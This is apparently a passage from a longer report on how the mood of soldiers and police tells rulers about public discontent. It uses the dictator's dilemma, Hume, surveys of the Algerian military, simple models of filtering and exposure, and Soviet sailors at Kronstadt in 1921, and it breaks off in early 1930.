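# Soldiers and police as a source of information about public discontent, and what happens when machines replace them

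## What can rulers learn from the mood of their soldiers and police?

In 1961 an internal bulletin of the Chinese army reported on the soldiers who guarded the country's leaders. One of them, Chang Lichen, had said that peasants in the villages were eating worse than dogs had eaten in the past. After the bulletins leaked out of China, the Hoover Institution at Stanford published them as *The Politics of the Chinese Red Army* (1966), edited by J. C. Cheng, and Time printed excerpts in *The Nude on the Basketball Court, and Other Chinese Stories*.

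A ruler needs soldiers and police to carry out his orders, and he has reason to worry that one day they will stop. He can also learn about public discontent from them. A private whose parents pay taxes and hand over grain hears from them when a policy hurts them, and sooner or later his officers hear his complaints. A ruler who punishes open criticism may therefore learn from his own barracks that a policy has gone further than people will bear.

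*Enforcers* are the soldiers, police and other state employees who coerce people on a ruler's orders. A *conscript* is a person whom the law compels to serve in the armed forces for a fixed term, and who normally goes home afterward. *Legitimacy* is the public's acceptance that a ruler has a right to their obedience. *Public tolerance* is how much hardship people will bear from a policy before they resist it. People who consider a ruler legitimate may still resist his policies. For example, a farmer may think that the government has every right to levy grain and still bury half his harvest when the levy leaves his family too little to eat. A ruler who knows only that people accept his right to rule will not foresee this resistance.

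### Why a feared ruler hears so little

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998). He observed that a dictator can command almost anything except his subjects' minds, and cannot use threats or money to find out whether people worship him or only act as if they do. Wintrobe's example is Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. He could learn nothing about his playing from their applause, because they would have applauded anything.

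According to this argument, the more a ruler threatens people, the less they will risk telling him what he does not want to hear. He then knows less about how many of them want him gone, so a more powerful ruler has more reason for fear. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania. In late 1989 he condemned unrest in the city of Timişoara from a balcony in Bucharest, before a crowd that Party officials had gathered. Tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square in 1968, but this time the crowd jeered. Cameras caught his astonishment, and he was dead within four days.

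Some rulers have understood the problem well. In January 1962 Mao Zedong told more than 7,000 officials, "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below." By democracy he meant letting people speak before the Party's centre decided, not letting them choose the centre. In the speech, later printed as *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference Convened By The Central Committee* (1978), he compared the leadership to a factory that cannot produce anything without raw material. He also described a lively provincial meeting at which everyone stopped talking when the provincial Party secretary walked in. He criticised such secretaries but said that he himself gave way whenever all his colleagues disagreed with him, a claim few of the officials present would have wanted to dispute.

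It does not follow from Wintrobe's reasoning that repression makes a ruler less safe, and Gehlbach and colleagues built a small formal model to see when it does. The model also allows a rough estimate of what better information would be worth. In it a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor his opposition can observe which. Both see a public signal, such as a crowd that cheers. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because more people engage in preference falsification, which means stating in public an opinion they do not hold, usually from fear. If *p* is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone has cheered, then after the cheers the chance is

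*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

The closer *q* comes to 1, the closer this falls back to *p*, and the cheers have told him nothing.

Repression has a second effect, which helps the ruler. A state with a large security apparatus can mobilise it cheaply, since the men are already on the payroll. If the ruler mobilises in advance, he pays the cost and is certain to survive. If he does not, the opposition can challenge him at a cost *k* to itself, and it wins if he is unpopular. Since holding power is worth 1 to either side, the opposition will challenge when the probability that he is unpopular exceeds *k*.

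The table works this through for three levels of repression, with invented figures: *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.3.

| Chance that an unpopular ruler still gets cheers (*q*) | Chance that he is popular, given cheers | Worth of mobilising, after its cost | What happens after the cheers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 0.1 | The opposition believes the cheers and stays at home. The ruler need not mobilise. |
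| 50% | 57% | 0.4 | The ruler gambles that the cheers are real, the opposition gambles that they are not, and he falls 43 times in 100. |
| 90% | 43% | 0.8 | Nobody believes the cheers. The ruler mobilises, and 43 times in 100 he had no need to. |

Ceauşescu, on this account, was in the middle row and lost.

Suppose that the ruler also receives a truthful private report on his popularity, for instance from his barracks. Gehlbach and colleagues do not include such a report, but it can be added to their model. At 10% the report is worth nothing to him, because he is safe anyway. At 50% it lets him limit mobilisation to when he is unpopular, which raises his expected payoff from 0.57 to about 0.74. At 90% his payoff rises from 0.80 to about 0.89, because he avoids needless mobilisations. The moderately repressive ruler therefore gains most with these figures. The gains would differ with other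 figures, but the reason for the pattern is fairly general. A ruler gains from good information when he would otherwise be guessing, and he guesses least when repression is either so light that people speak freely or so heavy that he puts troops on the street regardless.

A report on soldiers' mood helps a ruler only if it is truthful. If soldiers are as frightened as everyone else, they will feign support too. In the model, even an accurate report has limited value because the opposition never sees it. Part of the ruler's trouble is that his opponents doubt his popularity when it is real. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that partly competitive elections help him because they also persuade opponents, which a private report from the barracks cannot do.

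### Whose opinion does he need to know?

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many obey the few. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, because there are more of them, so governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". Hume granted that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but such a ruler must still have led his mamluks (the slave soldiers of Egypt) or his praetorian guards (the emperor's household troops) "like men, by their opinion".

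Hume argues that a tyrant cannot control his guards by fear alone, because one man's physical strength is limited. He can terrify a province only because other people carry out his orders, and those people must already obey him for some reason other than terror. Hume says the same of hope of reward, since nobody expects pay or office from a man whose authority is not yet established. Fear and self-interest can strengthen authority once it exists, but Hume thinks it is founded on opinion. He distinguishes opinion of interest, the belief that this government does people good and that no better one is easily available, from opinion of right, which includes the belief that the ruler is entitled to his power. That belief in entitlement is close to what this report means by legitimacy.

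Hume then says that opinion of interest makes a government secure when it prevails among the people generally "or among those who have the force in their hands". A ruler therefore most needs to know what his enforcers think, because he can survive for years while badly wrong about the public if he is right about his enforcers. If he has no interest in his subjects' welfare, he will care what the public thinks only as far as it can change his enforcers' minds or bring out more people than they can handle.

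Hume's argument is about power. It becomes an argument about information only if we also assume that the enforcers' opinions follow the public's. Hume's own examples fit that assumption badly. The sultans bought their mamluks abroad as boys and brought them up as soldiers apart from the population, so a sultan could learn little about the public from their mood. A ruler with an army of village conscripts may learn something from its mood about the villages as well as about his own safety.

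Soldiers' obedience can also hide their discontent. Hume remarked that a ruler's power rests partly on "the presumed opinion of others". A guard may obey because he supposes that the other guards would, and they may obey because they suppose the same of him. Every man in such a unit could be disaffected without showing it, and a ruler who judged by their conduct would notice nothing until one of them disobeyed.

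### Being told and being stopped

Writers on soldiers and tyranny mostly discuss whether the troops will fire. This concerns the *check*, the limit on a ruler that exists because enforcers can refuse. *Information* is what the ruler learns from their mood, whether or not anyone refuses. The two occur together so often that an example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose conscripts are ordered to collect a grain levy in a hungry district, and one of them tells his bunkmates that the levy will starve the village. Someone reports the remark. The next morning the conscript loads the grain like everyone else. The ruler gets his grain, and if the report reaches him, he also learns which policy is hurting people and why, while he can still lower the quota. But he doesn't learn how much weight to give the complaint, because soldiers grumble about everything and this one gave up nothing by speaking.

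Suppose instead that the conscript says nothing in the evening, then refuses to load the sacks in the morning and won't say why. The ruler loses one man's labor, or the whole company's if the others follow. He can be sure that something is seriously wrong, since a man does not risk a court martial over a trifle, but he does not know what. The conscript may pity the villagers. He may also be ill, afraid of an ambush or angry about his pay, or the farmers may have bribed him. The ruler could cut the quota, send a doctor or shoot the man, and the refusal gives him little help in choosing.

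If the conscript says that the levy will starve the village and then refuses to collect it, the ruler learns the reason for the refusal and has some ground for believing it, because the conscript has risked punishment. This is the best evidence of the three, but it usually arrives latest, when orders are already failing and the ruler would find that out without any report. The stated reason can also mislead him, since a man facing punishment will prefer a respectable reason to an embarrassing one.

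Soldiers can inform a ruler about discontent without checking his power, or the reverse. A highly disciplined regiment whose men talk freely will inform him but never refuse his orders, while sullen conscripts who desert at night limit what he can do but tell him hardly anything. The two effects do reinforce each other, however. A ruler reads reports of grumbling partly because grumbling may forecast refusal, so he would have one less reason to read them if his troops could never refuse. He would still have reason to read them because the villages may revolt or simply stop planting.

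Soldiers can act as a check on rulers without refusing an order, if the rulers believe they might refuse. In December 1989, during a large protest in Sofia, Bulgaria's new leader Petar Mladenov remarked that it would be better if the tanks came, but they did not come. In CACR's interview *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov thinks that the crews might not have obeyed and that tanks might have brought still more people onto the streets, though he cautions that the evidence is not firm. If he is right, the leaders were restrained by their own estimate of the soldiers' mood, without a mutiny.

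### The claim, and how to test it

The mood of soldiers and police may reveal public discontent earlier, or more truthfully, than a ruler's other sources. Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army before he became Stalin's enemy, made a strong version of this claim in a line quoted in *Changes in the Red Army*: an army reproduces the society around it and catches every one of that society's illnesses, "usually at a higher temperature". If he was right, soldiers share the public's mood but feel it more intensely, which would make trouble easier to spot in the ranks than in the streets. This is only a maxim, though, and it needs checking against cases.

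Rulers can have more sources of information about discontent than Wintrobe's account suggests. Dimitrov's book *Dictatorship and Information* describes how Communist states used the Party, the secret police and reporters who wrote only for officials to measure discontent. Citizens' complaints and opinion polls provided more information. The mood of soldiers and police is useful to rulers only if it adds something to these sources, and a few kinds of evidence bear on whether it does.

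- **Dates.** It counts for the claim if soldiers' complaints about a policy reached the ruler before other reports of the same grievance did, and against it if he already knew. The Chinese guards are a case in point. The CCP CC Central South Bureau's *Comments by Chairman Mao* (1960), dated 31 December of that year, transmitted Mao's remarks on a Party committee's report about disaster relief in Xinyang, and an archive now files the document under the famine. A guard's remark about village food need not have been the first that Mao heard of hunger.
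- **Agreement with independent records.** Harvest figures, death registers and archives that open after a regime falls can show whether the soldiers were right. A ruler's reaction cannot show it. If he changes the policy, that proves only that he believed the report.
- **Differences between units.** If soldiers are passing on news from home, units recruited in the worst-hit districts should complain most. If all units complain alike, or complain mainly about their own rations and leave, the ruler is learning about his barracks.
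- **Candour.** Soldiers live under closer watch than almost anyone else, and the claim fails if they hide their views as well as civilians do, or better.

Some evidence from East Germany suggests that soldiers may not be candid about their views. Because the country introduced conscription only in 1962, De Juan, Haaß and Pierskalla, in *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats*, were able to compare officials who had done military service with officials who had not, using a database of more than 370,000 personnel files. They estimate that conscripts received 600 to 1,000 hours of political education in eighteen months. Former conscripts reached higher ranks and more often joined approved bodies such as the German-Soviet friendship organisation, but they were less willing to volunteer in them as treasurer or spokesperson. In surveys before 1989, former conscripts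 professed stronger socialist convictions than people who had not served, but after 1989 they professed weaker ones. The researchers conclude that service had taught them to fake loyalty.

The evidence is indirect, since it concerns officials in later life rather than what conscripts said to each other in private, and after 1989 people had new reasons to play down a socialist past. It is still a reason not to assume that soldiers will reveal what the public thinks. Conscription gives rulers a chance to hear the public's grievances, but in East Germany it also seems to have trained young men to keep those grievances to themselves.

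Dimitrov raises a different objection, which would hold even if every soldier spoke his mind. He argues that lack of information did not bring down the Communist governments of Eastern Europe, which knew a good deal about the discontent but could not act on it. His evidence deserves weight because it comes from documents written only for officials, which he collected from several dozen archives over fifteen years. But Communist states were unusually diligent in collecting information, and a military junta or a monarchy may have known far less. If he is right, the mood of soldiers and police could give a government early and accurate warning and still make no difference to what it does. Showing that such a warning mattered therefore requires evidence that the ruler received it and that he had the means and the will to change course.

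## How does public discontent travel through the ranks to the ruler?

A warning from the barracks passes through several people before it reaches the ruler. Suppose a government doubles the price of fertiliser while a farmer's son is doing his military service far from home. His mother writes that the family has sold its ox. He tells the man in the next bunk, a corporal overhears, and an officer mentions it in his weekly summary. Staff at headquarters condense hundreds of these summaries into a *mood report*, an internal official account of what soldiers are saying. One page of it reaches the ruler, who must then guess what it implies about several million farms.

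Any of these people can stop the news from reaching the ruler. The recruiters may have taken no farmers' sons. The mother may not tell her son because she doesn't want to worry him, the son may not trust his bunkmate enough to tell him, and the officer may leave the ox out of his summary because he thinks it reads better that way.

### Who ends up in the ranks

An army can stand in for the public only if it recruits men from all parts of it. A draft lottery comes closest to this because it picks men by chance. Thailand holds one every April. According to The Nation's *Thailand draft 2026* (2026), men who turn 21 that year must report, along with men up to 29 who have not yet completed the process. Those who are fit and not exempt draw either a red card, which means service, or a black card, which means none. A critic of the government is as likely to draw red as a supporter is, so on the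 day of the draw the men who draw red should have, on average, the same opinions as those who draw black.

Chance fills only some of the places, though. In Bang Sue, a district of Bangkok, the forces needed 36 recruits in 2026, according to AFP's *Rouge ou noir* (2026). About 15 men had already volunteered, which left a group of 68 to draw lots for the other 21 places. Twenty-one men are too small a sample to represent a district well. If 30% of its young men resented the government, the intake could easily contain four such men or nine. Across a hundred districts of that size, the sampling error would shrink to about one percentage point, so a government could judge the mood of a region from a lottery intake much more reliably than that of a neighbourhood.

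Pooling districts still leaves out people who never draw a card. Women do not draw, and the army can excuse men who are ill or have a family to support, although a rise in food prices may hurt their households most. Volunteers are a growing part of the intake. AFP reports nearly 30,000 nationwide in 2026, 50% more than in 2024, and the South China Morning Post reports that they now fill the whole quota in some districts. In September the three services opened another 25,000 places for volunteers (Thai PBS, *กองทัพเปิดช่อง “คนรุ่นใหม่” สมัครคัดเลือก “พลทหารอาสา” 2.5 หมื่นนาย*, 2026).

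Observers cited by AFP attribute the rise in enlistment to nationalism after Thailand's border clashes with Cambodia, but according to the South China Morning Post, most of these men want the wage. Their motive affects what officers can learn from them. Patriotic recruits probably think better of the government than their neighbours do, whereas those who enlist for the money come from households that are short of it and could tell an officer a good deal about hardship, at least until army pay relieves it.

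A draft can create some of the discontent that officers overhear, even when the draw is fair. In 1969 the United States began drafting men for Vietnam in an order set by a lottery of birth dates. Researchers interviewed members of the high school class of 1965 before and after the lottery. Men with low numbers, who faced the earliest call-up, had become more antiwar and more Democratic in their voting than men with safe numbers, according to the abstract that Washington Monthly reprints, and traces of the difference remained in the 1990s. Since the numbers were assigned by chance, the risk of being drafted must have caused the change. An officer listening to draftees in 1970 would therefore have heard the country's opinion of the war mixed with young men's feelings about having to fight in it.

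Other armies recruit unevenly by region. Tunisia's army takes most of its men, especially in the lower ranks, from the interior, which governments have neglected for decades in favour of the coast and where many protests begin. The political scientist Sharan Grewal surveyed 72 retired senior Tunisian officers and found that those from the interior were almost twice as likely as those from the coast to side with protesters, according to a summary on the political science site Good Authority.

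An army that recruits unevenly across regions can distort a ruler's estimate of public discontent. Suppose the interior has a third of the population but supplies two thirds of the soldiers, and 60% of people there are discontented, compared with 15% on the coast. If soldiers are as discontented as people in their home region, 30% of the public is discontented, but 45% of the army is. If discontent on the coast then rises to 45%, the national figure rises by 20 points and the army's by only 10. A ruler who relies on the army therefore hears too much from the interior and learns late of trouble on the coast.

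A conscription law does not guarantee that many families have a son in uniform, since a country may draft only a few thousand men a year. *Divided loyalty*, a study of more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, therefore separates conscription from the military participation rate, the share of the population in the forces. It did not find the expected effect of conscription on how soldiers treat protesters. This finding concerns soldiers as a check on the ruler rather than as a source of information, but it weakens the common assumption that a conscript army is bound to be close to the people.

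### Do soldiers think as civilians do?

The best direct evidence comes from Algeria. In February 2019 Algerians began to march every Friday against the paralysed president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who wanted a fifth term. He resigned on 2 April, but the marches went on for another year. Researchers could hardly send interviewers to barracks in a country that had put a pollster under house arrest, so they recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements and offered them phone credit worth less than a dollar. *Algeria's Uprising* (Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec, 2019) compares the answers of 7,293 civilians, more than half of whom had protested, with those of 1,727 people who said they were serving or former military personnel.

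Between 80% and 90% of soldiers and junior officers supported the protests in Algeria, nearly the same share as among protesters. Support was 20 to 30 points lower among senior officers and civilians who had stayed at home. Among protesters, 82% said the country needed a complete change of political system, as did similar shares of the lower ranks, compared with 68% of non-protesters and 58% of senior officers.

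In this sample, the lower ranks resembled the protesters more than they resembled everyone else. If most Algerians had stayed at home, a ruler who assumed the whole country felt as the lower ranks did would have overestimated the discontent. The resemblance fits Trotsky's maxim that an army catches society's illnesses at a higher temperature, but it could also be demographic. The lower ranks are mostly men, many of them under 30, and young men may have been overrepresented in the marches too.

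The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only 44% of the military respondents were still serving. The rest had returned to civilian life, so their agreement with civilians proves little about the views of serving soldiers. All the respondents used Facebook, and the researchers warn against reading the percentages as national figures. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, although only 90 respondents were senior officers.

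Soldiers of every rank disagreed with the protesters on some subjects, including the army's budget, its role as referee of politics and whether to investigate its abuses in the 1990s. A ruler could have learned from his soldiers that the public was sick of corruption, but they would have given him the wrong idea of how the public viewed the army.

In *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, Grewal (2023) continued the survey until February 2020 and screened more carefully for impostors. He asked whether a sergeant outranks a corporal. Of the people who claimed military experience, 72% answered correctly, compared with 37% of the others, and he dropped those who got it wrong. He also dropped anyone whose answers were inconsistent, such as officers too young for their rank. This left 2,235 people, a third of them on active duty.

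Grewal reminded a random group of soldiers of the marchers' chant that the army and the people are brothers, then asked whether the military would obey an order to repress the protesters. Nearly all of them already knew the chant. The reminder made conscripts about 10 points more likely to expect restraint and volunteers about 8 points less likely. Grewal suggests that the chant made conscripts notice how much they had in common with the marchers and made volunteers notice how they differed. An army of volunteers may therefore react to events differently from the public, and at times in the opposite direction.

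Without the reminder, conscripts and volunteers gave much the same answers. Grewal thinks his advertisements may have missed the poorest conscripts, who had no internet access. A draft reaches such men, an advantage barracks have over many surveys.

Who serves in the army can also affect whether civilians protest. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, reminded some Algerians that their army consists largely of conscripts. Those who were reminded expected less repression and became more willing to protest. They thought that officers might defend the regime but that conscripts would identify with the protesters. A ruler who recruits from the whole population may learn more about its discontent, but he also gives people a reason to protest more boldly.

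### Keeping in touch with home

*Exposure* is the share of enforcers who live under the same conditions as the public or stay in close touch with people who do. It depends at first on who is recruited, and later on letters, leave, visits and now telephones. Grewal argues that conscripts keep their friends and social circles because they serve so briefly, whereas career soldiers' ties to civilians weaken over the years. An Algerian conscript serves for twelve months, so he was a civilian within the past year.

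The state feeds a soldier while he serves, so he cannot tell from his own meals how well his village is eating. He depends on what his family tells him, and they may write cautiously because they expect a censor to open the letter. But the censor can also inform the ruler, since he reads the family's complaints whether or not the soldier repeats them. The Red Army's political staff used soldiers' mail this way in the 1920s.

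Service may also change how a conscript interprets the news. Bove (2022), in *Military Culture and Institutional Trust*, studied European countries that abolished the draft and found a gap in trust in institutions between men who had served and men who had not. Women of similar ages showed no such effect. Bove attributes the gap to service forming men into a close community with uniform values. If he is right, new recruits are better evidence of public opinion than men about to go home, but they have also had the least time to learn whom they can safely complain to.

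### Why a soldier might be franker than a poll respondent

A careful person will tell a pollster that everything is fine, because the pollster is a stranger who writes down the answer. In the barracks, a soldier grumbles unprompted, perhaps after a letter with bad news, to people who share his room and food, and most armies tolerate some grumbling. He can also attribute the opinion to others by saying that the men in the next platoon are fed up. Grewal used the same device when he asked respondents what "the military" would do rather than what they would do themselves, so that nobody had to admit to disloyalty or a readiness to shoot.

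On the other hand, soldiers have reason to hide their discontent. They cannot avoid being overheard the way a civilian can refuse to talk to a pollster. An informer may sleep two beds away, and officers control their leave, duties and punishment. The East German conscripts who apparently learned to feign socialist conviction lived in these conditions. Some soldiers will instead exaggerate their discontent, because complaining helps them fit in or because they know officers are listening and hope for better boots. Officers also hear mainly the loud men, whereas a pollster asks everyone the same question and can count the answers.

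The Algerian surveys partly tested candour by including *list experiments*, which let people admit a sensitive opinion without revealing it individually. Half the respondents see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus the sensitive one. Everyone says only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. In Grewal's military sample, 45% said openly that they opposed the army's coup of 1992, and the list experiment gave 51%. In the 2019 survey, which also covered civilians, 24% said openly that they wanted the army chief removed, and the list experiment gave 28%.

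These people were hiding little, but they were answering an academic questionnaire online during a mass uprising, and most of the military respondents had already left the army. A conscript whose sergeant can hear him has more reason to keep quiet, and neither survey measured what soldiers say to one another.

### From the barracks to the ruler

An officer who reports that his men are unhappy may be asked what he did to cause it, so he may tone the report down, and the officer above him may do the same. *Filtering* is this loss or softening of bad news as it passes up a chain of command. In Algeria, senior officers would have been the last to handle such reports before they reached the ruler, and they had less sympathy for the protesters than any other rank. They might therefore have softened the news without intending to deceive.

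A simple model shows how filtering and exposure combine. It is an illustration, and its figures are invented. Let *p* be the share of the public that is discontented and *w* the exposure of the enforcers. Exposed enforcers are as discontented as the public. The others are insulated, and a share *q* of them is discontented. *Insulation* covers the measures that reduce exposure, such as better pay, separate housing, distant postings and selective recruitment. Finally, *s* is the share of bad news that survives reporting. The share of discontented enforcers that the ruler reads about is then

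*s* × [*w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *q*].

Suppose 30% of the public is discontented, and an army has exposure of 80%, with 10% of its insulated soldiers discontented. Of every 100 soldiers, 80 are exposed, and 24 of those are discontented. Two of the 20 insulated soldiers are also discontented, for a total of 26. The news passes through three layers of officers, each of which passes on 70% of what it receives, so the number reported falls from 26 to 18, then 13, then 9. Over three layers, *s* is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343.

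| Situation | Public discontent (*p*) | Exposure (*w*) | Discontent in the ranks | What the ruler reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 30% | 80% | 26% | 9% |
| Hardship spreads | 60% | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| Hardship spreads and the ruler insulates his forces | 60% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| The whole public is discontented and the forces are insulated | 100% | 20% | 28% | 10% |

In the first two rows the reported level is badly wrong, but the figure nearly doubles, so the ruler will notice that something has happened if he compares each report with the last. In the third row public discontent has doubled, just as in the second, but the report has fallen from 9% to 7%, so he sees an improvement.

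Knowing exactly how much his officers suppress would not help the ruler either. Suppose reports put discontent in the ranks at 7%, and he corrects perfectly for the filtering to get the true figure of 20%. If he still believes that exposure is 80%, he will calculate that between 22% and 23% of the public is discontented, when the true figure is 60%. To avoid this error, he would have to keep track of who his soldiers are and how they live, but rulers who insulate their forces seldom consider how this affects their knowledge of public opinion.

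Heavier filtering by officers can hide a crisis from the ruler even if nothing else in the army changes. If frightened officers begin to pass on 55% at each layer instead of 70%, public discontent of 60% will reach the ruler as 8%, slightly less than in the ordinary year. Officers may well filter more just as conditions get worse, since that is when reporting bad news is most dangerous. A shorter chain of command loses less information. With a single layer that passes on 70%, the ruler would see 18% in the ordinary year and 35% when hardship spreads. This is an argument for political staff who bypass the commanders and report directly to the ruler, provided that they have no reason to please him.

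The model counts discontented men but leaves out their reasons, which staff also tend to drop when they condense real reports. A ruler who reads that 17% of his soldiers are unhappy does not learn that the cause is the price of fertiliser. A single surviving sentence about the ox might be more useful to him than the percentage, because it would show him which policy to change.

The ruler also needs to know how near the public is to the limit of its tolerance, which he can learn only from experience. Suppose that farmers once rioted when half the public was discontented and exposure was 80%. The mood reports would have stood at about 14%, and he might sensibly treat that figure as his danger line. Once he has cut exposure to 20%, the reports cannot reach 14%. Even if every subject were discontented, they would show 10%, almost the figure he remembers from an ordinary year.

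## What did Soviet soldiers and sailors reveal about the villages between 1921 and 1930?

Soviet peasants fought the seizure of their grain in 1921 and the drive to force them into collective farms in 1930. Most soldiers and sailors came from villages, so both crises are useful for checking whether enforcers pass on their families' troubles, how early they do so, and what a government does when it hears about them.

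### What the sailors heard at home

Kronstadt is an island fortress in the Gulf of Finland that guards the sea approach to Petrograd, now St Petersburg. Its sailors helped the Bolsheviks take power in 1917 but rebelled against them in March 1921. They held the island for sixteen days, then lost it to troops who attacked across the ice.

The peasants' grievance dated from the Civil War between the Bolsheviks and the White armies. To feed the cities and an army of about five million men, the government sent armed squads into the countryside to take surplus grain. *Kronstadt 1921* (Avrich, 1970) describes how these squads often took grain that families needed for food or seed. Peasants hid more than a third of the 1920 harvest, but most tolerated the government while the Whites might still win and bring back the landlords. Peasant risings spread quickly after the last White general fled in November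 1920, although the grain policy had not changed. The Cheka, the secret police, counted 118 separate risings in February 1921.

Peace also allowed the sailors to go home on leave for the first time in many months. By official figures, more than three quarters of them were of peasant origin. Stepan Petrichenko, a senior clerk on the battleship Petropavlovsk who later led the revolt, told an American reporter that Bolshevik censorship had hidden conditions at home from men at the front or at sea. When they came back, he said, "our parents asked us why we fought for the oppressors". He had spent the summer of 1920 in his own village, where he watched the grain squads at work. Squads at roadblocks also stopped some travelling sailors and searched them for illegal food.

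Petrichenko said this after his defeat, when he had good reason to present the revolt as the people's cause, but the government's behaviour at the time supports him. Its officials saw that home visits were damaging morale and cut back leave to stop the men hearing from home. The crew of another battleship, the Sevastopol, protested angrily in December 1920, and the restrictions also meant that the government learned less from its men.

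The sailors also had troubles of their own. Scurvy broke out in the fleet that winter, the men lacked boots and warm uniforms, and Trotsky, as Commissar of War, had replaced their elected ship committees with appointed commanders. An officer who listened to them in January would have had difficulty telling complaints about the villages from complaints about conditions in the fleet.

The demands that the Petropavlovsk's crew adopted on 28 February make the distinction easier to draw. Avrich thinks only one of the fifteen, the abolition of the fleet's political departments, applied specifically to the sailors' own situation. That slightly understates their interest, since they also stood to gain from equal rations and from the removal of Communist detachments from the armed forces. But the list does not mention leave, although the Sevastopol's crew had recently rioted over it.

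The eleventh demand, the peasants' own, was for full freedom to use their land and keep cattle, provided they hired no labour. The sailors also wanted freedom for peasant organisations, the release of people imprisoned for taking part in peasant movements, and an end to the roadblocks, which hurt hungry townspeople as much as villagers. They did not explicitly mention the seizure of grain. Avrich reasonably infers that the eleventh demand implied its abolition, but peasants had already told Moscow far more clearly that they wanted this.

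### Did the revolt cause the New Economic Policy?

In March 1921 the Bolsheviks replaced the grain seizures with a tax in kind, a fixed share of the harvest, and let peasants sell the rest. They later allowed private shops and small businesses. These changes were called the New Economic Policy. Von Geldern notes in *Kronstadt Uprising* that people widely assume the revolt inspired the policy, but the dates Avrich gives are evidence against this.

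| Date | Villages and policy | The fleet |
|---|---|---|
| November 1920 | Lenin begins to consider a tax in kind. | |
| December 1920 | Peasant delegates attack the seizures in front of Lenin. He keeps them. | The Sevastopol's crew protests over leave. |
| 8 February 1921 | Lenin outlines a tax in kind to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. | |
| 15 February | | A Party official warns of a rising within two or three months. |
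| 24 February | The Central Committee receives a detailed draft of the tax. | |
| 28 February | | The Petropavlovsk's crew adopts its fifteen demands. |
| 2 March | | The sailors form a revolutionary committee. |
| 15 March | The Tenth Party Congress adopts the tax. | The siege is in its second week. |

The peasant delegates to the Congress of Soviets, the national assembly, were a better source for Lenin than the sailors. In December he sat in on their closed session and took notes for his colleagues. One delegate said, "I can saw wood under the lash, but one cannot cultivate under the lash." Another proposed taking a fixed percentage of grain and cattle, which is close to what the government later did. Lenin still thought it too early for such a change, partly because the Whites might return. Avrich attributes his change of mind by February to the growing unrest. The fleet was a small part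 of that unrest. At least 165 large bands of insurgents were active that winter, by the count in New Politics.

Avrich concludes that Kronstadt did not bring about the New Economic Policy, though it may have hastened it. Many Bolsheviks admired state control and regarded the peasant smallholder as a petty capitalist. The congress that had to approve the tax opened on 8 March, during the revolt, and Avrich thinks the news removed any remaining doubts. The delegates already knew that peasants hated the seizures. Now they saw that men the Party had celebrated as heroes hated them too and were ready to fight. It is impossible to say how much the revolt persuaded the delegates as evidence about the villages and how much it frightened them, because the sailors held a fortress where a foreign army might have landed once the ice melted.

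Before the mutiny, the government could have learned about discontent in the fleet from the sailors who were leaving the Communist Party. About 5,000 Baltic sailors left in January 1921 alone, and the Kronstadt organisation lost half of its 4,000 members between August and March. Mett (2023), in *The Kronstadt Uprising of 1921*, quotes a resolution in which the fleet's Communists reported that 20% of sailor members had left between June and November, and blamed the methods of the fleet's political directorate. Other officials blamed the wartime recruitment drives, which they thought had let in unreliable men. Officials had therefore received the figures without much softening, but they looked for the cause inside the Party, even though many of the sailors had just come back from their villages.

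Lenin's best-known remark about Kronstadt, that it was a flash which "lit up reality better than anything else", introduces a point about exiled landowners and capitalists rather than a lesson he had learned from the sailors. In *Speech Delivered At The All-Russia Congress Of Transport Workers* (1921), he divided the forces in the struggle into workers, peasants, and these exiles. He said the revolt had exposed the exiles as an enemy lying in wait, because their newspapers had welcomed the idea of Soviet rule without the Bolsheviks. He made the remark on 27 March, twelve days after the party congress had adopted the tax, so it can't record how he came to favour it.

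Later in the speech he turned to the peasants, who had saved the state by giving up grain without payment and, he said, "can no longer stand the strain". He argued that they were exhausted and wavering, and that the exiles hoped a little push would start an avalanche. His outline for a speech to the congress is better evidence that he took the revolt partly as a sign of discontent in the villages. It lists two lessons of Kronstadt. The first was to tighten discipline in the Party and fight the rival socialist parties harder, and the second was to satisfy the middle peasants as far as possible.

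In public, Bolshevik leaders gave little weight to the sailors' complaints. A week after Lenin's speech, Trotsky (1921), in *The Kronstadt Mutiny*, called the revolt a link in a chain that the imperialists of all countries were forging against Soviet power. Bolshevik writers also claimed that raw village recruits had replaced the heroes of 1917, and one described the typical rebel as "a peasant lad in a sailor suit". Avrich doubts that the fleet had changed so much, since veterans led the revolt. But if the claim was true, the sailors' complaints were better evidence of what villagers thought.

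The government granted the peasants' main economic demand but none of the sailors' political ones. It also purged the navy of dissidents, filled the cadet schools with Young Communists, and gave up its plans for a popular militia of peasant and worker volunteers. Lenin proposed scrapping the Baltic Fleet, but Trotsky talked him out of it.

### A report every five days

The peace with the peasants lasted about seven years. At the end of 1927 they were selling the state too little grain at the low prices it set, and the government began to arrest people for withholding it. By June 1929 one million of some 25 million peasant households had joined collective farms, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Liquidation of the Kulaks as a Class*. Stalin then sped up collectivization. On 30 January 1930 the Politburo secretly ordered officials to confiscate the property of the *kulaks*,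 the supposedly rich peasants, and to deport many of them. Officials often applied the word to anyone who resisted.

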